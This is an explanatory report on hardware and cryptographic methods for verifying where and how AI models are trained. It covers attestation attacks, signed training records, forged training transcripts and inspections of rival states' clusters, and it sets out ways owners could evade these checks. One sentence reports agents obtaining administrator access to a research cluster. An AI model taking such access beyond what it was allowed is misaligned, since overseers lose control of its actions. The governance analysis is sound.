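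Attestation is weakest when a state wants to check a rival that owns the data center. The rival controls the hardware, the operating system and the guards, and can take as long as it likes. It could extract a key from one processor and use it to sign reports about an entire cluster. A government could easily afford $1,000 of equipment, and the risk to its reputation would do little to deter it if it expected to keep the tampering secret. The verifying state would need inspectors with access to the machines, or hardware that resists its owner much better than these CPUs do.

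### Repairing the memory and revoking keys

Intel recommends a mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, that adds a cryptographic integrity check to encrypted memory. Intel says this gives additional protection against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM. The check does not stop WireTap or TEE.fail, which read memory traffic without changing it. AMD's newest server chips hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but this does not stop an interposer, which reads the memory connection directly.

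To stop these attacks from reading data, manufacturers would have to make the encryption vary with every write, as the older SGX did. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the encryption engine of existing processors with an update, and they expect the attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. As of 2026, Sakurai also considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

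Revoking a stolen key is quicker, but somebody has to know about the theft. The theft can be hard to notice because a forged report has a valid signature and the thief can remove the interposer afterwards. Once it is discovered, the manufacturer needs time to investigate and distribute the revocation. Issuing a new key for the same processor helps little if the attacker still has the machine, because they can repeat the attack.

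### Proving who owns a machine

Normal attestation identifies a machine's software but not its surroundings. Sakurai proposes that the organisation guarding a machine should vouch for it, using the unique number that identifies each CPU:

1. The organisation reads the number from a certificate or report signed by the chip's manufacturer, and checks the signature.
2. It issues its own certificate for that number.
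3. During attestation, the verifier checks the manufacturer's evidence as usual, then compares the CPU number in it with the one in the organisation's certificate.

A thief who extracts a key from a second-hand server can still forge reports, but the manufacturer's certificate links that key to the second-hand CPU, which is not on the organisation's list. The organisation can also withdraw its own certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel processors.

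The method assumes that nobody can tamper with the listed machines. A run on 10,000 GPUs might use 1,250 servers with two CPUs each, and a thief with the key from any of those 2,500 CPUs could impersonate a listed machine from anywhere. If each CPU had a 1 in 100,000 chance of having its key stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 2.5%. In a dispute between states, the organisation that signs the list may itself be under suspicion.

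Intel is developing a similar scheme. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The first version of Intel's tool, announced by Benny_Intel, a moderator on the company's forum, extracts the identity numbers these statements need. Sakurai notes that the scheme covers only Intel's TEEs. AMD already certifies special attestation keys for registered cloud providers, but other organisations cannot easily use them.

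Rezabek and colleagues rely on a second chip instead of a list of CPUs. Many servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that can attest to how the machine started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the verifier checks that its measurements match those from the TEE. An attacker therefore cannot combine a TEE report from a machine at home with a TPM report from a real data centre. They built a prototype on Intel machines at Google Cloud, but AMD's TEE lacks some of the measurements the method needs. A TPM report takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds, which hardly matters in a training run that lasts weeks. The method still depends on the provider to guard its hardware against physical attacks.

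The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that do not necessarily trust one another, asks for more evidence. As Sakurai describes it, members visit a machine, may attach a tamper-evident radio tag, and vote on whether to add its CPU to a shared register. This comes closer to what rival states would need, because the owner cannot approve its own machines. It costs more than signing a certificate, and only the tag or a later inspection can detect what happens after the visitors leave.

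### Locating a GPU by its timing

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a method that uses neither the manufacturer's keys nor the owner's certificates. A customer runs a program that measures how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of memory. The pattern depends on the chip's physical layout and stayed almost unchanged during six hours of heavy use on one GPU. It can also show that a provider has substituted an older type of GPU for NVIDIA's B200, because each half of a B200 takes measurably longer to reach the other half's memory than its own.

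To estimate the GPU's location, Alpay and Alpay time signals between its host and computers at known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the host can be no farther away than

100 × *t* kilometres.

For a rented B200, the fastest reply to a measuring computer took 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine was within 79 kilometres of that computer. Combining measurements from 168 computers put the machine within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations in the test. Precision depends on having measuring computers near the machine. An earlier measurement used 30 computers that were farther away and could not distinguish Sofia, the claimed site, from Reykjavik.

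A host can delay its replies but cannot make them arrive faster than light allows, so a fast reply is good evidence that the host is near, while a slow one proves very little. A dishonest host might forward the request to a computer in the approved place. Alpay and Alpay argue that the GPU's timing pattern prevents this, because another GPU would have a different pattern. But they compared two different products, and they rely on earlier work for the claim that GPUs of the same model can be told apart. A host that controls the operating system might also record the pattern and replay it.

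Alpay and Alpay concede that the method is not tamper-proof and recommend it for cooperative hosts. They suggest it could help enforce rules about which countries may hold certain AI chips, for which 44 kilometres is often precise enough. The method would not protect a tenant from an interposer, because a guarded data centre and an attacker's workshop could both lie within that distance.

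## Signed records of each training phase

An attestation report identifies a machine and the software it started with, but not the model it later trained. Outsiders who want to know how a model was made usually have to rely on the developer's account. Morrison (2025), who worked in US healthcare regulation for 17 years, describes a similar problem there. She reports in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* that companies still submit test reports as PDFs or even screenshots. She now works for EQTY Lab, a start-up that uses attestation to produce signed records of AI training.

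### EQTY Lab's scheme

EQTY Lab (2024) announced its system, Verifiable Compute, for servers that connect Intel's TDX virtual machines to NVIDIA GPUs. The company promises a record of every data file and program used in training. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, a report on building guarantees into AI hardware, summarise the method from EQTY's white paper:

1. When the machine starts, the CPU and GPU use their hardware keys to sign a record of the software they have loaded.
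2. A session key, meant for one period of work, signs any code or data that the machine loads afterwards.
3. The developer gives an auditor detailed logs with all the software and data, and the auditor checks them against the signatures.

The auditor also needs a reason to trust the session key. The hardware-signed record should therefore include the key's public half, which others use to check signatures, and the private half should never leave the TEE. Otherwise a developer could create a key on a laptop and use it to sign any list of files.

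According to Hedera, EQTY's software combines the attestations from a series of steps into one manifest and records a timestamp for it on Hedera's public ledger. The timestamp makes it hard to invent a record later and backdate it, but a false manifest can still receive a genuine timestamp.

### A chain of three statements

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on data D1 with code C1, which yields weights W1. Reinforcement learning with tasks D2 and code C2 then turns W1 into W2. Finally, an evaluation program C3 runs the model with weights W2 on test questions D3 and produces a result. In this simplified version of the scheme, the machine signs one statement for each phase. The hashes are shortened to four characters, whereas real ones often have 64.

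| Hash of | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software at start-up | 41c7 | 41c7 | 88d0 |
| Code loaded | a80d (C1) | 1e64 (C2) | 6b77 (C3) |
| Data loaded | 5b12 (D1) | 70ae (D2) | c3f9 (D3) |
| Weights loaded | None | 9f3a (W1) | e205 (W2) |
| Output | 9f3a (W1) | e205 (W2) | 24d8 (result) |
| Previous statement | None | d19b | 73ce |

If the developer leaves out the reinforcement learning statement, the evaluation starts from weights e205, but the only earlier output on record is 9f3a. If the developer repeats reinforcement learning with different tasks and gets weights 5ff0, the old evaluation statement does not match them. Changing e205 to 5ff0 in that statement would invalidate its signature.

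A program that only copies a file could also output W1, and the machine would sign a genuine statement about that program. The last row prevents the developer from later substituting this statement for the original pretraining statement, because the reinforcement learning statement contains the original's hash.

The chain would remain intact even if the developer trained the model further after the evaluation and released the new version. Someone would have to compare e205 with the weights served to users to detect the change. Anthropic's prototype, which is meant to tie each answer to particular weights, could help.

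A real pretraining run would need far more than one statement. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3, whose training on 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. If each restart began a new session, pretraining alone would produce 467 statements, each starting from the previous one's last checkpoint. If each of 2,000 eight-GPU servers signed its own statement for each session, there would be about 934,000 statements, and software would have to combine them before anyone could review them.

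Hashing the checkpoints also takes time. A processor core that hashes two gigabytes a second would need more than eight minutes for a one-terabyte file. A hundred cores could each hash a hundredth of the file in five seconds, and one of them could then hash the list of results.

### Withholding a key until the evaluation exists

EQTY Lab says its system can halt an AI system if required controls are missing. A developer or regulator could apply such a rule to the example by keeping W2 encrypted until the evaluation is complete:

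1. The reinforcement learning program encrypts W2 inside the TEE and gives the decryption key only to a key broker.
2. The broker releases the key to a machine that attests to running the approved evaluation program C3.
3. That machine tests the model and signs the evaluation statement.
4. The broker checks the signatures, the links between the statements, the approved code hashes and the result.
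5. If everything passes, the broker releases the key to the machines that will serve the model.

The evaluation machine needs the key before the evaluation statement exists, so the broker has to trust C3 not to leak it. The broker should count how often it releases the key for testing, because a developer could run the test repeatedly and submit only the best result. If an unsafe model had a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, it would have a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 runs.

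This rule binds only a developer that trained the model inside the system. Petrie and Aarne point out that a TEE makes it harder to falsify a record but does not stop anyone from running other software on the same hardware. A developer that trained W2 without encryption would already have a readable copy and would not need the broker. Petrie and Aarne suggest that accelerators could run firmware that requires regular authorisation, which a regulator would grant only after auditors had received evidence about recent use. Chip makers would have to cooperate, because the chips accept only firmware signed by their manufacturers.

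### What the signatures leave open

The chain is good evidence that the machines loaded these files and this code in this order, provided the hardware is genuine and nobody has stolen its keys. TEE.fail demonstrated such a theft. The chain does not show that the data is harmless, since poisoned documents also have valid hashes.

The chain also doesn't show that a program does what its name suggests. C3 might be called a safety test but report a pass for every model. Petrie and Aarne mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example of corporate deception. A hash of the engine software would have identified the program used to cheat in the tests, but someone would still have had to read the program to discover it was cheating.

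Anyone who reviewed the code and data would learn many of the developer's secrets, so Petrie and Aarne propose automating the review. Developers could build models through an interface that blocks forbidden work, or software could scan their code and usage data. Alternatively, a developer could make a specific claim, such as how much computation a run used, and the software would check only that. The session key would then sign a certificate that the run had passed. The auditor would not see the model's details but would still have to trust the checking software.

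A complete record of one training run doesn't rule out another run on machines that the developer never mentioned. Hashes taken when a program loads also don't reflect changes made to it while it is running.

### Checking a program while it runs

A common attack on running programs redirects code already in memory without changing the program's file. When a GPU program calls a subroutine, each thread stores a return address that determines where it continues afterwards. If the program copies too much data into a nearby buffer, the excess can overwrite that address and send the thread to a location the attacker has chosen. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reproduces such an attack and describes a system built to detect it.

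WarpGuard records the path a program takes as it runs, and a verifier checks that path for jumps that are not in the program's control-flow graph, a map of the jumps its code permits. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so recording each one separately would produce a very large record. But NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp usually execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard therefore makes one entry per warp, which can shrink the record by a factor of up to 32.

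Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, also cover attacks on the handover from the CPU to the GPU. The CPU chooses which GPU program to launch and how many threads it gets, and an attacker who changes those choices can alter the result even if every program follows a permitted path.

| Attack | Would hashing the GPU program just before launch detect it? | WarpGuard's check |
|---|---|---|
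| Redirecting the CPU program | No | Compares its path with the map |
| Redirecting the GPU program | No | Compares each warp's path with the map |
| Altering the GPU program before launch | Yes | Identifies the program by its contents |
| Launching a different legitimate program | No | Lists the programs allowed at each launch point |
| Changing the number or grouping of threads | No | Checks the launch settings against a policy |

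In the three-phase example, this could catch an intruder who made the evaluation machine run a harmless but irrelevant test. It would not help against the machine's owner, because WarpGuard assumes that the operating system, the GPU drivers and the program that records the path have not been tampered with. Its threat model also excludes attacks that insert new code, although NVIDIA GPUs can execute code from ordinary writable memory. An intruder who changed a few of the model's weights might not alter the program's path.

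The prototype runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. Lindenmeier and colleagues tested it on general benchmarks and eight inference workloads, and they describe the slowdown as moderate. They did not test training on a cluster, where the verifier would have to process records from thousands of much larger GPUs.

### Attesting one program inside a virtual machine

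An attestation report about a confidential virtual machine might not identify which program uses the secrets inside it. Many clusters run on Kubernetes, whose administrators can normally open a command line inside a virtual machine and start their own programs. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) therefore attests each program separately before giving it any keys.

The system first attests the virtual machine and the GPU. A module in the virtual machine's operating system then hashes the machine learning program, signs the hash and sends it to a key service that runs in its own TEE. The service releases the decryption keys only if the hash matches the user's policy. An administrator who opens a command line receives no keys, and the module also disables the usual tools for copying a program's memory. Such a service could act as the key broker in the example if a rule about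 earlier statements were added.

Attesting the virtual machine and GPU took 1.1611 seconds on average, and attesting the program added only 0.0147 seconds, or about 1.3%. The test program did nothing except exit, so the result does not show how long measuring a large training program would take. Confidential computing itself caused a much larger slowdown, reducing throughput by 35.0% to 62.8% on one H200 GPU, with the largest losses when the GPU handled few requests at a time.

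NVIDIA's own tests on Blackwell showed an average loss of only about 4%. The two results are not directly comparable, since Schambach and colleagues used an older GPU and a model with only 8 billion parameters, which leaves less computation to hide the delay from encrypted transfers. Neither test involved training.

EnclaveX is still a prototype. The researchers used a pre-production Intel CPU whose attestation signature the standard software could not verify, so they skipped that check. They also skipped some GPU measurements and installed a signing key by hand. Their threat model includes attackers who probe memory, but the system relies on Intel's TDX, which TEE.fail defeated by probing memory.

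### Recomputing samples of a GPU's work

Many older GPUs, including NVIDIA's A100, have no TEE. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) uses a CPU's TEE to check training on such GPUs. The paper focuses on differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence a model. During training, the software caps the gradient from each example and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave it out and claim it was added.

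In their design, the TEE keeps the official copy of the weights and adds the noise itself. The GPU does the heavy calculation:

1. The TEE sends the GPU the current weights and specifies which examples to use next.
2. The GPU calculates the capped gradients, averages them and commits to the answer.
3. The TEE then decides at random whether to repeat the calculation. The GPU cannot know in advance which steps it will check.
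4. If the answers agree closely enough, or if the TEE does not check this step, the TEE adds the noise and updates the weights.
5. If a check fails, training stops and the model gets no certificate.

If the TEE checks each step with probability *p*, and the GPU returns seriously false answers at *M* steps, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*.

With *p* = 0.1, the TEE has a 10% chance of catching a single false step, a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten, and a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50.

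Even honest results rarely match exactly, because CPUs and GPUs round numbers differently. A company could exploit any tolerance for rounding by pushing the model slightly in its preferred direction at every step. The TEE therefore adds up the small differences it finds and stops the run if the total exceeds a limit. When a difference is unusually large, the TEE repeats the calculation at higher precision, and it accepts only a limited number of these doubtful cases. In an example from Ge and colleagues, the remaining tolerance lowers the chance of catching an attack equivalent to 40 false steps from 98.5% to about 95.8%. The figure assumes an attack like those they tested and is not a worst-case guarantee.

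Ge and colleagues chose 50 false steps as the threshold at which cheating becomes worth detecting. With up to 50 false steps, their attacks improved five of six tasks by less than one percentage point or metric point, and the sixth by about 2.3. In tests on two datasets, an attacker became no measurably better at telling whose records the model had learned from. These tests are limited evidence about privacy, because the simulated company was trying to make its model more accurate. Ge and colleagues calculate that a company trying to expose one particular person could, in the worst case, increase the formal measure of privacy loss by a factor of hundreds.

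The checks added 4.4% to 14.9% to training time on language tasks. Training entirely inside the CPU's TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as training on the GPU. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can verify a calculation without revealing its inputs, can slow training more than 1,000-fold even for a model with 10 million parameters.

These results come from small models, and the language tests involved fine-tuning existing models. A frontier cluster has far more computing power than the CPUs beside it. If the TEEs together were 1,000 times slower than the GPUs, they could keep up only by checking one step in 1,000, and the chance of catching at least one of 50 false steps would fall to about 5%. The method also does not keep the weights secret, because the unprotected GPU holds a copy of them.

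### Products and prototypes

EQTY Lab's scheme has gone furthest towards commercial use. The company says it delivered the system in December 2024 to its first clients in the life sciences, finance, media and the public sector. In July 2025 it announced a deployment, which it called a "reference implementation", on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs at SCAN, a British computer company. Morrison demonstrated the record on MindEye 2, a research model that reconstructs images from brain scans. These examples show that the product can record AI work, but they are much smaller than a frontier pretraining run across thousands of machines.

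Mithril Security has developed a similar tool, AICert, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists as open-source software for verifiable training. EQTY Lab has extended its product to AI agents. In a 2026 press release, the company describes a version that signs its records on a separate NVIDIA BlueField processor, and says an agent cannot compromise that processor through software on the host. That separation would matter in an incident like OpenAI's in July, when agents obtained administrator access to a research cluster.

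Petrie and Aarne expect records based on TEEs to be relatively quick to deploy but probably not secure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted access to the hardware. They think the records may still be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. The Volkswagen case gives some reason for doubt, since dozens of employees took part in that deception.

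## Checking a rival's training runs

If two rival states agreed to restrict how they train their most powerful models, each would want proof that the other was complying. A developer's own signed records would not be enough, because a state that owns the machines can extract their keys and sign false records. It can also order its cloud companies, chip makers and developers to help with the deception.

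*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes checking such an agreement by combining records kept on chips with inspections. The scheme covers large collections of AI accelerators but not consumer computers. The Chinchilla of the title is a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022.

### Hashes, inspections and transcripts

The scheme works as follows:

1. Firmware on each accelerator occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in memory and stores a hash of it on the chip.
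2. Whoever trains a model keeps a transcript of the run, including the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose accelerators at random from a register, confirm that nobody has tampered with them, and read the stored hashes.
4. The owner supplies a transcript that accounts for the weights behind each hash.
5. The inspectors recompute parts of the transcript on a cluster that both sides trust, and check that the run followed the rules.

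Suppose a state claims that 1,000 accelerators ran weather forecasts in March, when they trained a forbidden model. If the inspectors choose one of these accelerators to check, they may find hashes of weights that appear in no declared run. The state cannot find other weights that produce the same hashes. It could still write a false transcript in which permitted training appears to lead to the forbidden weights, so the inspectors recompute parts of the transcript.

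### How many checks are enough

Let *f* be the fraction of records that are false, and suppose the inspectors check *k* records at random. Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − *f*. If the checks are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding a false one. If only 0.1% are false, the inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a million accelerators as for 10,000.

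The formula also applies to parts of a transcript. If checkpoints divide a run into 10,000 equal segments, recomputing 300 of them repeats 3% of the training. For a run that used 100,000 accelerators for 90 days, the trusted cluster would need 3,000 similar accelerators for 90 days. With ten times as many checkpoints, recomputing 300 segments would take a tenth of that computing time. But if each checkpoint takes a terabyte, the owner would have to store 100 petabytes instead of 10.

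### When the formula misleads

Inspectors cannot sample an accelerator that is missing from the register, however many checks they make. The owner may have hidden it or bought it before the logging firmware existed, or the rules may exempt people who own only a few. Shavit acknowledges all of these gaps.

The sample also has to be random. If the owner learns where the inspectors are going and hides half of the false records from them, the chance of detection in the 1% example falls from 95% to 78%. The checks must be independent as well. Suppose the accelerators are split equally among 100 buildings, and one building does all the secret training. If inspectors reduce travel by checking 100 accelerators in each of three buildings, they have only a 3% chance of catching it.

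The inspectors also have to accept small differences caused by rounding. If their tolerance lets half of the false segments pass, the chance of detection again falls to 78%. If the tolerance is too strict, they will accuse honest owners. Even if an honest segment fails only once in 1,000 checks, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

### Forging a training history

An owner who could forge a transcript that recomputes correctly would defeat all of these checks. Shavit's transcripts build on proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. In that scheme, whoever trains a model saves checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats some of the training steps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as honest training.

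In 2022, Zhang and colleagues showed that a forger could fake the record of a training run with much less computation than the run itself would take. The forger starts with the finished weights, invents a series of earlier weights, and slightly alters the training examples so that each set of weights appears to lead to the next. Fang and colleagues then found forgeries that took even less computation and worked against more versions of the check used on these records. They concluded that nobody could prove such a check secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

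*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes the defences against forgery that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed in 2023. The owner has to start from verifiably random weights, so a forger cannot choose a convenient starting point. The order of the training data must also be random, which defeats any forgery that needs particular examples at particular steps.

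Another defence relies on models temporarily memorising the data they were just trained on. If a transcript lists certain documents as training data from shortly before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should predict those documents unusually well. If it does not, the owner may have added harmless documents to the transcript that the model was never trained on.

An owner can also join parts of two genuine runs and present them as one. Only the segment at the join is false, so 300 random checks among 10,000 segments have a 3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues instead recommend checking every segment with tests that take little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

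Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments. Random ordering does not work when the model generates its own training data during reinforcement learning, because that data does not exist in advance. Inspectors would have to check separately that nobody had designed the data-generating process to help a forgery.

A program labelled as training could also load finished weights hidden in its data. To prevent this, inspectors could require the code to follow the normal structure of training, in which each weight update depends on calculated gradients. The owner could still hide something in the part of the program that runs the model, but the inspectors would have less code to examine closely.

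### Four questions and six layers

An honest transcript of one run does not show what else the owner did. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as the owner described it?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared clusters do any large undeclared work?
- Does the owner have any undeclared clusters?

A cheating state will choose the method least likely to be caught. If inspectors have a 99% chance of detecting false transcripts but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the state will hide a cluster and face roughly a 20% chance of being caught. The proposal covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, so a state could still break a rule on a small scale.

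Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to address all four questions.

| Layer | Evidence | How a state might defeat it | What could still expose the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of code and data | Extract a signing key or exploit a flaw in the chip | Network traffic that does not fit the signed records |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Keep secret work inside machines that the taps cannot see into | Higher power use than the declared work requires |
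| Analogue sensors and recomputation | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Declare useless calculations to explain the power | Chip records of the code that actually ran |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Use a small, loyal team | Technical evidence that does not depend on loyalty |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Choose staff who lie well | A colleague who contacts the inspectors privately |
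| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Strong counterintelligence | Inspections and interviews |

Like network barriers, the layers protect best if they fail independently. A single flaw in the computer that analyses evidence from two layers could defeat both.

When the evidence is ambiguous, inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and then demand that the owner pause the cluster. This sequence would give an honest owner a chance to explain a false alarm before facing a penalty.

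### A certificate for each workload

In the layer built into the chips, the hardware itself produces the evidence. Baker and colleagues rely on secure boot, which lets a chip load only approved firmware and operating software. The approved software issues a signed certificate for each job, and the owner should be unable to turn it off. A developer's voluntary record does not have this protection. The process has four stages:

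1. **Declaration.** The owner states whether the job is training or inference, and which parts of memory will hold the weights and the data.
2. **Logging.** The approved software records the code and monitors how data moves. In training, accelerators repeatedly combine their updates to the weights, so the software can be suspicious if supposed weather data moves in the same way.
3. **Signing.** The chip signs a certificate that confirms the log.
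4. **Checking.** A program in a TEE or on a jointly trusted cluster examines the logged data, checks the declaration and runs any required evaluations. It may report only whether the job passed.

The approved software has to observe what happens inside the cluster. If it checked only what entered and left, the owner could disguise forbidden weights as an ordinary results file. But nobody has yet found a reliable way to identify weights and data that the owner has deliberately obscured. Baker and colleagues list this problem among the main research problems.

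An owner might delete an incriminating certificate, so each chip should keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued. Each certificate can also record the computing time it covers. In a 30-day month, 10,000 accelerators supply 7.2 million accelerator-hours. If the certificates cover only 6.5 million of those hours, the owner has to explain the other 700,000, equivalent to nearly 1,000 accelerators running all month.

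Approved accelerators would also have to attest to one another, as in the SL5 draft, so that the owner could not mix in accelerators that keep no logs.

### Evidence from outside the chips

If inspectors relied on certificates alone, they would have to trust chips that the suspected state controls and may have designed. Security researchers have often defeated the protections built into chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Replacing flawed chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

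Separate devices can be simpler, and inspectors can attach them to existing chips. A network tap copies samples of the data passing between machines. A single connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap can keep only a small part of the traffic. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but engineers would have to alter some of the fastest connections in the machine.

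If the GPUs encrypt the traffic between them, as NVIDIA's newer machines do, a tap's recordings will be unreadable. The owner would have to give the keys to an analysis computer that both sides trust, or turn off the encryption. Even with readable data, nobody has fully solved the problem of showing that a cluster ran only the declared program.

Inspectors could use analogue sensors to measure power use without reading any data, then check whether it exceeds what the declared jobs should need. This comparison is difficult because a chip may use less than 1% or about 90% of its computing capacity, depending on the program. An owner could also declare the same job twice or add pointless calculations to explain the power used by secret work. Inspectors would therefore have to look for duplicate jobs and examine the code for such calculations.

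A more drastic option is to make secret training impractical on the declared clusters. The Alignment Forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests measures such as erasing the accelerators' memory every few minutes. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to work around them.

People who work on a training run can reveal violations without any new hardware. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be only 18%, so a cheating state has a strong reason to keep the team small. Their decisions to report would also not be fully independent, because a state can vet, watch and threaten them all.

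Baker and colleagues suggest giving employees regular private meetings with inspectors, along with anonymous reporting and financial rewards. They consider these personnel measures the quickest to introduce but cannot say how well the measures would work. As AI systems take over more engineering, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

### A processor that could enforce the rules

Petrie and Aarne propose hardware that could enforce an agreement as well as check it. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) equip an accelerator with a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator's work and compares it with the agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the hardware from tampering.

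In the stronger version of the design, data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. The processor can then check the accelerator's work without trusting the accelerator, and block data that would break a rule. Petrie and Aarne think a third party might be able to build this by modifying the accelerator's network controller.

The processor could, for example, count the operations in a training run across many accelerators and stop the run at an agreed limit. It could also require fresh authorisation periodically, or stop accelerators from exchanging data with machines outside an approved cluster. The parties could change an outdated rule through a software update that enough of them had approved.

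To check past training, the enclosure only has to show signs of tampering, because a state that opened many enclosures would be caught. Signs of tampering are not enough to guarantee future behaviour, since a state could openly leave the agreement, remove the guarantee processors and continue training. Petrie and Aarne therefore want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when someone breaks in, though a false alarm could destroy an expensive chip.

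Adding these parts to all leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the whole change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

Retrofitting existing machines would be quicker. A device in a spare expansion slot might be able to read an accelerator's memory, but a sophisticated owner could feed it false data, and it would be easier to detach than a built-in processor. Changing the firmware would be quicker still, but an attacker with access to the chip may be able to make it accept altered firmware by disturbing its voltage while it checks the signature.

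Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that developers might tolerate extra costs of 1% to 2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulation required the hardware, and 20% with high-level support. For $10 billion of accelerators, that is $100 million to $2 billion. These estimates do not show that anyone can build the system at those prices.

### Which mechanisms are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 proposed mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Where earlier studies disagree, Ansari uses the more cautious rating. Five of the mechanisms monitor how people use computing power.

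| Mechanism | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Do not cover privately owned clusters |
| Software that recognises AI training | Currently deployable with cooperative owners; near-term against deliberate evasion | Little testing against disguised training |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can divide work between providers |
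| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Scientific simulations can look similar |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development | No functional prototypes |

The software in the second row identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the test conditions were cooperative. A state that wanted to conceal training could change its pattern of power use or spread the work across several providers. High accuracy in ordinary data centres is therefore weak evidence of how the software would perform in an inspection.

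Counting operations would directly test compliance with rules based on computing power. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but regulators depend on those developers to report the figure. One design would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

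The H100 already has counters that record its activity, and adapting them would be the cheapest approach, but NVIDIA designed them for finding faults, and firmware can access them. Ansari recommends such counters for domestic regulation of cooperative companies and an enclosed guarantee processor for stronger protection. A processor that handles all of the accelerator's traffic might slow the accelerator down, and Ansari found no published work on how much.

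The mechanisms that treaties need most are the least mature in Ansari's ranking: counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and enforcement built into hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years, for a total of 5.5 to eight years. Petrie and Aarne give a similar range, though their best case is almost two years shorter. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

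These delays matter because a few companies currently make almost all advanced AI chips, and governments can require changes from them much more easily than from many manufacturers. Ansari warns that this concentration may weaken before the mechanisms are ready.

Baker and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic because they include evidence from people and from devices that inspectors could add to existing clusters. They agree with Ansari that tamper-proofing need not be perfect. Ansari compares the standard to that of nuclear inspections, in which inspectors need a good chance of noticing interference but do not have to make it impossible.

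### Finding hidden clusters

A state could follow every rule in its declared data centres while training a forbidden model elsewhere. Satellite and infrared images may reveal large buildings and their heat, but the state could put a cluster underground or underwater. It could also divide the work among many small sites, as companies increasingly do in ordinary training.

Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors can track the chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Suppose a register lists two million chips and a state has diverted 10,000 of them, or 0.5%, to a secret site. If inspectors picked 600 serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that the state could not produce without taking it from the secret site.

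These checks work only for chips on the register. Inspectors would have to trace many chips sold before the agreement, and they would miss any made in a secret factory. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might still find such a factory, because many people have to build, supply and operate it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) could make diverted chips less useful by preventing them from running without authorisation, but only if the state could not remove the protection.

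Falling costs also make hidden training easier. As chips and training methods improve, a cluster too small to matter today could later train a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues do not expect verification to prevent this indefinitely. They see it as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences for when others can build them too.

### Protecting secrets and detecting back doors

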